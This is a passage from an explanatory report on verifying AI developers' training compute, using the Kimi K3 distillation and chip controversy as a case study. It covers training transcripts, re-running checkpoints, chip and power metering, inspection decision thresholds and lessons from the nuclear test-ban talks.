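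Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute and Nathan Lambert of Ai2 made the argument more fully in Punto Informatico's *La Casa Bianca accusa Moonshot di aver copiato Claude Fable*. Hancock doubted that distillation alone could produce such a strong model so soon after Fable. Lambert said that if distillation were enough, everybody would have a K3. He argued that distillation mostly passes on a model's style, and that matching Fable's abilities requires reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to do through another company's paid service.

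The timing argument is strong for pre-training, which takes months, but weaker for a last round of post-training. Training K3 once on as much text as DeepSeek used in the last stage of R1's training, about 6.4 billion tokens, would take

6 × 104 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

and 2,000 H800s working at the rate of V3's pre-training would finish in under two hours. Collecting and checking the answers would take much longer, but could fit into two weeks. The 15 days also count only from public release, so anybody with earlier access would have had more time. Fable can't be where most of K3's ability came from. It could have contributed something at the end, and Kratsios's wording, "for the development of" K3, is loose enough to cover that.

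There is better evidence that Moonshot learned from older Claude models. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at abilities such as coding, reasoning and tool use. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, about as much as DeepSeek used in that last stage of R1. After K3's launch, a screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude spread. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers.

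A model that calls itself Claude has almost certainly trained on text that Claude wrote. The developer may not have collected that text on purpose, since a lot of it is on the web, and the name doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it. The evidence best fits Punto Informatico's conclusion that Moonshot probably distilled Claude but used models older than Fable. The publication also cites Elon Musk's testimony that his company had distilled OpenAI's models and that the practice is common in the industry.

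According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into the final K3. The teachers were Moonshot's own, but that doesn't show what text they learned from.

### An uneven set of abilities

On 23 July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of K3's hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.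 K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking.

The Decoder added that K3 also lagged far behind the leading models in mathematics and suggested that both gaps could be signs of distillation. Distillation could plausibly explain the hacking gap because the public versions of the US models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer collecting their answers would get few examples of attacks. AISI and CAISI switched those safeguards off for the US models they tested, so the gap they measured is probably wider than the gap between K3 and the models Moonshot could have learned from.

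But a developer that had distilled nothing could easily produce a model with the same profile. It might have focused on coding for customers, had little data on attacks, or trained a somewhat weaker model whose shortfall shows most on the hardest tasks. The gap in mathematics fits distillation poorly, because distilled models have gained most there. The test results are also preliminary, and K3's overall score comes from a single benchmark.

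The profile helps in judging how surprising K3 was, but it can't show which chips Moonshot used or how long it ran them. A verifier that relied on the coding leaderboard would have put K3 close to the best models and calculated a large apparent gain. Including the hacking and mathematics results lowers the estimate of K3's general capability, which reduces the apparent gain.

### Which explanation the evidence supports

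Restricted chips, distillation and better methods don't exclude one another, and K3 may well owe something to all three.

| Evidence | Restricted chips | Distillation | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials' statements, February and July | Weak support | Weak support | None |
| Anthropic's count of exchanges, February | None | Support, for older Claude models | None |
| Yang's talk, March | None | None | Support |
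| V4 and K3 reports and weights, April and July | None | None | Support for the design, not for the size of the gain |
| K3 calling itself Claude, July | None | Support, but not for Fable in particular | None |
| Fable's release two weeks before K3 | None | Against Fable as the main source | Slight support |
| Weak hacking scores, July | None | Slight support | None |
| Hardware fingerprints, November | Strong support | None | None |

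The November fingerprints matched V4-Flash, V4-Pro and K3 to Blackwell, so the officials were probably right about the chip generation. K3's pattern also fits the GB300s that Kratsios named. The official who spoke to Reuters was wrong to expect that DeepSeek would remove the traces, at least from the first V4 models. V4's fingerprints contradict the report that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's chips, unless DeepSeek created the starting weights on Nvidia chips and then moved the run to Huawei's. The guess by Tencent's analysts that Moonshot had no large supply of GB200-class systems now looks doubtful.

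The claims about Inner Mongolia and Thailand remain unsupported, since the fingerprints don't reveal location. If Moonshot did train in Thailand, it may have done so legally. Tom's Hardware cites a recent deal between Tencent and Oracle as a sign that US companies may still provide Blackwell hardware to Chinese customers abroad.

### Chips and efficiency are separate questions

A model learns no more from a FLOP on a Blackwell chip than from one on an H800. Moonshot's use of restricted chips is therefore not evidence against its 2.5x claim, although faster chips would have made a larger run easier. V4-Flash, for example, has the strongest fingerprint evidence of the six models but, if DeepSeek's token count is true, the smallest training compute in this comparison.

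The split between efficiency and compute in K3's improvement depends on its training token count, which is missing. As a rough calculation, if Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the run took 3.3 times K2's compute. Multiplying that by the claimed efficiency gain of 2.5x gives K3 about 8.1 times K2's effective compute. In log terms, efficiency then accounts for 44% of the improvement and additional compute for 56%.

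Now suppose that Moonshot trained on 31 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and that the real efficiency gain was 1.25x. Effective compute would again be 8.1 times K2's, but efficiency would account for only 11% of the improvement. Benchmark scores and the chip fingerprint would be the same in both cases.

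## What evidence would settle the question, and when should a verifier demand it?

Only Moonshot knows how many tokens it trained Kimi K3 on, and if it published the number, outsiders would have to take it on trust. A verifier could check the number if the developer had kept detailed records during training and let the verifier repeat small parts of the run. Researchers have tried this only on small models, and it can confirm a declared run but can't rule out undeclared ones. The check may also expose the methods that gave an honest developer its lead, so the verifier has to decide when its suspicion is strong enough to ask for one.

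### Repeating parts of the run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a training transcript for each model. It contains the training data in the order the developer used it, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals during training. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

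Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch as

error = distance between the two results / average distance the weights moved during the segment

An error of zero means an exact match. If the two versions had moved equally far in unrelated directions, the error would be about 1.4. The verifier has to choose a cut-off between these two values.

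Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original training, and a government that did this routinely would need as much as all the developers it audited. Re-running a sample of segments would cost far less. Take the invented developer that used DeepSeek-V3's design, trained on 59.2 trillion tokens and declared 14.8 trillion. Suppose it saved 100 checkpoints and left three-quarters of the text out of the record for every segment. Re-running any one segment would expose the omission and use 1% of the declared chip-hours, which would cost about $53,000 at $2 an hour. If only 5 of the 100 segments were false, a random sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time.

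An honest re-run won't match exactly either, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the sums. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. On a GPU, thousands of threads finish in a slightly different order each time, so the results of two identical runs gradually diverge.

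Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences when a finished model generates text and find a fairly simple remedy for each, such as whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own chips, but GPUs run faster when the order of operations can vary. A verifier would probably have to accept some noise, and would need similar chips to the developer's to keep that noise small. In the small experiments so far, the noise was smaller than the mismatch that undeclared data caused.

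### Making the record hard to fake

A developer could invent a transcript. It might claim, for example, that the finished weights were its random starting weights and that it had done hardly any training. Choi and colleagues block this by making the starting weights depend on the data. They use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if one letter of the file changes. The developer hashes every item of training data, d₁ to dₐ, then hashes the combined list with a number r of its own choice:

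seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. To pass off its model as the product of a different dataset, a developer would have to find a dataset whose seed happens to produce that model, and it has no quicker method than trial and error. If some starting values survive in the published weights, a verifier could also compare them with the values the declared seed generates.

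Shavit adds that the developer should hand over a hash of its data and settings before training begins, so that it can't change them after seeing the results.

Choi and colleagues also found a low-compute test for fabricated checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier can therefore sample 1% of the declared data and check whether the model's performance on each passage jumps at the checkpoint saved just after it supposedly trained on that passage. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and tried the tests on it, acting as the dishonest developer themselves.

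| False record | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier declared data after the join |
| Interpolation | Fills in that jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the declared data |
| Extra data | Trains on text it leaves out of the record | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch on re-running |
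| Missing data | Declares text it never used | Too many declared passages with no jump in performance |

Of these, gluing is most like a hidden run, because the second model could have trained for months before being joined to the first. Extra data is harder to find. The memory test missed it completely, since the verifier can't test passages it doesn't know about, and only re-running the segment confirmed it. A developer could also skip some declared text while adding undeclared text, which would keep the change in the weights normal, but the memory test should detect the missing text.

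The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run like V3's pre-training, that is about 35,000 chip-hours, or $70,000, excluding any re-running. Storage is cheap too. A full checkpoint of V3, including the optimiser's running averages, would take up roughly 8 terabytes, so storing a hundred would cost about $36,000 at the disk prices Baker and colleagues use.

But the GPT-2 run used about half a million times less compute than V3's. Encouragingly, the memory effect got stronger in larger models, up to a billion parameters, but it weakened towards the end of training. Nobody has proved that the tests catch every fake. A developer might disguise a large change by training with a lower learning rate than it reported, or submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem, and Choi and colleagues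 call their tests an opening proposal.

### What a verified run leaves out

The method works poorly for reinforcement learning. The model generates its own text during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance, and the seed no longer protects against working backwards from the finished weights. A verifier could in principle still re-run individual training steps. This gap matters more each year because compute for reasoning training has been growing much faster than compute for pre-training.

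The tests would probably also miss 6.4 billion tokens of distilled text if a developer slipped them into one or two segments. The last stage of R1's training used about that many, which is 0.04% of V3's pre-training text. A verifier could therefore be fairly confident that the developer had not understated a run's compute fivefold and still not know whether the model was trained on a rival's answers.

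The transcript covers only the training that produced this model, not earlier runs. A developer might split one long run into several and describe each as a new run that started from existing weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from a random seed. Taken literally, that rule would forbid R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, so a verifier would probably have to accept a chain of transcripts that leads back to random weights. That chain would still omit abandoned runs and experiments, since no finished model descends from them.

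The transcript includes synthetic training text but not the compute used to generate it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer hand over the program that generated the text. Re-running it on a sample would still miss the compute used to generate text that was later discarded. The verifier would need other evidence for that, such as records of chip activity from that time.

### Records of chips, power and people

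| Evidence | Was the final run larger than declared? | Were there other runs, experiments or synthetic data? | Were there undeclared chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | Yes, in small tests | No | No |
| Cloud provider's records | Sets an upper limit | Yes, on that provider's machines | No |
| Power and chip-hour meters | Set an upper limit | Yes, at the metered sites | No |
| Chip inventories and spot checks | No | No | Yes, for chips tracked since manufacture |
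| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so if a developer rents its chips, the provider's invoices would show whether it declared 2.7 million hours but paid for 10.7 million. Providers can also measure power draw and data traffic to judge whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but these measurements are too coarse to show which model the customer trained or how well. Provider records are of little use if the developer owns its data centre, as DeepSeek is thought to, or if the provider answers to the same government as the developer.

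Power meters can cover data centres that developers own. At 700 watts per chip, the H100's rated maximum, the invented developer's 8,192 chips would use about 7.4 gigawatt-hours in 54 days, while the 2,048 it declared would use about 1.9. Anyone with access to the meter would notice the difference, provided the meter covered all the chips.

Meters are much less exact about how many FLOP the chips did. The simplest method that Baker and colleagues describe is to count the active chip-hours and subtract the hours the declared work should have taken if the developer were efficient:

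hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × best likely utilisation)

If V3 trained at 60% utilisation, the declared work would account for only about 1 million of its 2.66 million declared chip-hours, leaving enough for a second, larger run. At 23%, which Epoch AI attributes to slow communication between chips, the declared work accounts for all the hours. A verifier that set the highest likely utilisation too high would accuse an honest developer whose design needed a lot of communication between chips, and setting it too low would leave dishonest developers room for another run.

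Electricity use is also an imprecise measure of FLOP, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the temperature and how much data the chip has to move, and because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The power patterns of different kinds of work could narrow the estimate, but someone would first have to work out what each pattern should look like on each type of machine. A developer could also hide a secret run by submitting a program padded with calculations that were never performed, to account for the hours the secret run took. Metering therefore works best where a small undeclared fraction of the compute wouldn't matter much.

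*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a more exact check on known data centres. The verifier would hash and timestamp all traffic going in and out, and the developer would later have to show that its declared work produces the same traffic. This would help detect unreported runs at those sites, but the paper excludes undeclared sites from its scope.

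To find undeclared chips, a verifier needs to know who owns each chip. Shavit suggests starting at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international body would count the chips there, record each owner in a directory and check a random sample every year. Each chip would also save a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspector who found a hash could ask for the transcript that explained it.

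A verifier can catch a large run by sampling fairly few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit has to be half the size of the run the verifier can reliably catch, because hashes saved before the run passes the limit prove nothing. The incriminating half takes about 115,000 chip-days at full speed, or 3.8% of the developer's chips if spread over a month. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of having saved a hash during that month, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.6% chance of holding incriminating evidence, and sampling 62 chips would give a 90% chance of finding one that does. If the work were spread over a year, the verifier would need to sample around 770 chips. Assuming 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that checking for such runs everywhere would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International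 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

That scheme needs chips with secure logging, which older chips lack. A directory that begins at the factory also wouldn't list the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers are thought to have moved already. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews the technical feasibility of chip tracking and inspections for treaties of this kind, but not whether states would accept them.

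Staff may know about all three kinds of hidden compute. Researchers would know about an oversized run, and electricians, builders and suppliers about a secret building. A model can have hundreds of contributors; Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office the verifier controls and review the parts of the declaration they know about. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody stood out for having talked. Interviews need no new technology, so they are one of the few measures a verifier could use soon. But a determined government could give the secret work to a small, loyal group, and this will get easier as AI systems do more of the engineering.

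### Proving a result without giving it away

To prove that its method works, an honest developer with a real innovation may have to reveal that method to its rivals' inspectors. The problem is worst for data, which developers publish least. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, weights and code and will keep them safe, and they leave confidentiality to later work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how far verifiers' demands could go. Developers would report large runs before starting them, and the treaty's technical body could refuse a run if its staff didn't get enough access to data. Inspectors would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, so a developer with a new technique would have to reveal it to get it approved.

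Developers may want to keep their hardware secret as well as their methods. A Chinese lab with smuggled Blackwell chips could have declared its FLOP truthfully, but a verifier would need similar chips to re-run segments of its training, so the lab couldn't prove its honesty without revealing that it had them. A treaty body that wanted truthful declarations might have to promise not to pass such information to customs officials.

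The usual proposal for protecting a developer's methods is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the chips and runs the tests, while the developer controls what leaves the room. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its records. Later it brings the files themselves into the cluster, where the machines check them against the hashes and re-run the chosen segments. The only output is a pass or a fail, which is too little information to reveal a dataset. With 256 chips as fast as DeepSeek's, re-running 1% of V3's pre-training would take a little over four days.

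The difficult part is finding machines that both sides trust. An American verifier might worry about chips designed by a Chinese company, and a Chinese developer might worry about hidden functions in Nvidia's. Simulating one type of chip on another avoids this problem, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip. Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the hardware the verifier needs. The developer would rerun a suspicious segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter gaps between checkpoints, and they would repeat the process until the remaining piece was small enough for the verifier to check.

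Confidential Computing, a security feature on some existing chips, encrypts data and lets only an agreed program read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. It may be adequate when a regulator is checking a cooperative company. It is much weaker against a state with full physical access to the chips. Security researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024.

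Restricted inspector access is closer to ready, because nuclear inspectors already work this way. The host's staff accompany them everywhere, and the inspectors read instruments on site instead of transmitting the data home. An AI inspector might count chips, read meters and ask employees an agreed list of questions without seeing any code. That could show whether a developer had more chips or used more chip-hours than it declared, but not what it had trained.

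In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that trusted clusters still had to be built and that tests to catch deceptive code and data still had to be invented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "readiness gap" between what such mechanisms can do and what a treaty among many states would require. So in 2026 a verifier could ask for meter readings, chip counts and interviews, but fully checking a leading developer's training run while protecting its secrets was still a research project.

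### When is suspicion strong enough to act?

Any action can be a mistake, and so can doing nothing. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of acting against an honest developer and L the cost of missing a real violation. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and waiting costs p × L. Acting is therefore better when

p > F / (F + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to L. If an inspection is a twentieth as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a public accusation is half as harmful as a missed violation, perhaps because it could break up the agreement, the threshold is about 33%. The table shows how both thresholds apply to the probabilities already calculated for models that beat expectations.

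| Apparent gain and assumed normal progress | Probability of hidden compute | Inspect? | Accuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x, normal progress 3x a year | 10% | Yes | No |
| 10x, normal progress 6x | 3% | No | No |
| 10x, normal progress 16x | 0.5% | No | No |
| 10x, equal weight on all three rates | 3.5% | No | No |
| 30x, normal progress 3x a year | 47% | Yes | Yes |
| 30x, normal progress 6x | 19.5% | Yes | No |
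| 30x, normal progress 16x | 4% | No | No |
| 30x, equal weight on all three rates | 10% | Yes | No |
| 30x, normal progress 3x, innocent causes allowed for | 18% | Yes | No |

Only one row justifies an accusation, and it no longer does once the verifier allows for distillation, longer reasoning and benchmark training. No gain, however large, would then raise a 5% prior to the 33% threshold, so a surprising score can justify an inspection but not an accusation.

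The 5% prior is already slightly above the inspection threshold. If inspections really have so small a downside compared with a missed violation, the verifier should also inspect developers whose models surprised nobody, and a score matters mainly when it lowers suspicion. But the threshold depends heavily on the size of that downside. If an inspection leaked a valuable method and so was a quarter as bad as a missed violation, the threshold would rise to 20%, and only the 47% case would exceed it.

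The rule also holds only if an inspection always finds the violation. If it finds only half of them, inspecting is worthwhile when p × ½ × L exceeds the inspection's cost, and the threshold doubles to 10%. The model with a 10x gain at 3x normal progress is then right at the threshold. A clean result would lower the probability of a violation to about 5%. If the re-run segments failed to match, and a mismatch were 20 times as likely from a dishonest developer as from an honest one, the probability would rise to about 69%, well above the threshold for an accusation.

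A verifier can take other steps besides inspecting or accusing. Baker and colleagues start with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive methods, a temporary shutdown of some data centres and finally partial penalties. The same formula can set a probability threshold for each step. If sending a letter does a thousandth as much harm as missing a violation, it is justified when the probability of a violation is at least 0.1%, so the verifier should write to every developer in the table. A shutdown would do so much harm to an honest developer that it needs much stronger evidence, unless waiting would let a dangerous run finish.

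The verifier has to ask for records before it is suspicious, because a developer can't produce checkpoints it didn't save or hash its data before a run that has already ended. An agreement would have to require developers to keep a transcript of every run above some size from the start. The verifier would then use the thresholds to decide which transcripts to open.

### Bluffs and refusals

A developer hiding compute can easily claim an innovation and decline to show it on the grounds that it is valuable. An honest developer with a real innovation might say exactly the same, so the claim alone should barely change the verifier's estimate.

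Shavit treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Refusal is stronger evidence when the developer could have cooperated safely. For example, if the initial probability of hidden compute is 10% and 95% of dishonest developers would refuse an inspection, the effect of a refusal depends on how many honest developers would also refuse. If half would refuse for fear of losing their methods, a refusal raises the probability to only 17%. If a trusted cluster protected their methods so well that just 5% would refuse, a refusal would raise it to 68%, so protecting secrets helps the verifier as well as the developer.

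A state that had fallen behind might also report suspicions about a rival's best model mainly to get a look at it. Choosing some inspections at random and limiting what inspectors may carry away would make this less attractive. Random inspections are also useful because a developer that knew the verifier investigated only surprising models could use its hidden compute to produce unsurprising ones.

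### The precedent of the test-ban talks

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar problem when they began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but the shock waves from an underground test looked much like those from a small earthquake. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and recommended a worldwide network of more than 150 monitoring stations, with inspectors to visit the sites of events that seismologists couldn't identify.

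New American test data then suggested that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the Geneva scientists had assumed, which meant many more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity might weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A verifier of AI training has the same problem if it revises its estimate of normal progress from 3x to 16x a year, because that changes which existing models look suspicious.

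The negotiators ended up haggling over the number of inspections. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand from about 20 a year to 7. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, offered 2 or 3. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where both countries went on testing for decades.

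An AI agreement could make the same kind of bargain by limiting very large runs in known data centres, which meters and inspectors can check reasonably well, and exempting experiments and small runs. Developers would then have a reason to shift work into the exempt categories, just as weapons designers moved their tests underground.

A later treaty shows how an honest state can come under suspicion. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves. American officials used a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the seismic energy than it does at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Soviet explosions therefore looked larger than they were, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely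 violations that many seismologists doubted. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on rules for measuring large tests on site.

A verifier that estimates compute from benchmark scores also depends on a conversion, the k in Ho and colleagues' equation, and could make the same mistake with a developer whose methods or data are unusual. The counterpart of the 1988 experiment would be a training run that both sides watched from start to finish. It would show how much capability that developer gets from each FLOP, which the verifier could use to judge the developer's next declaration.
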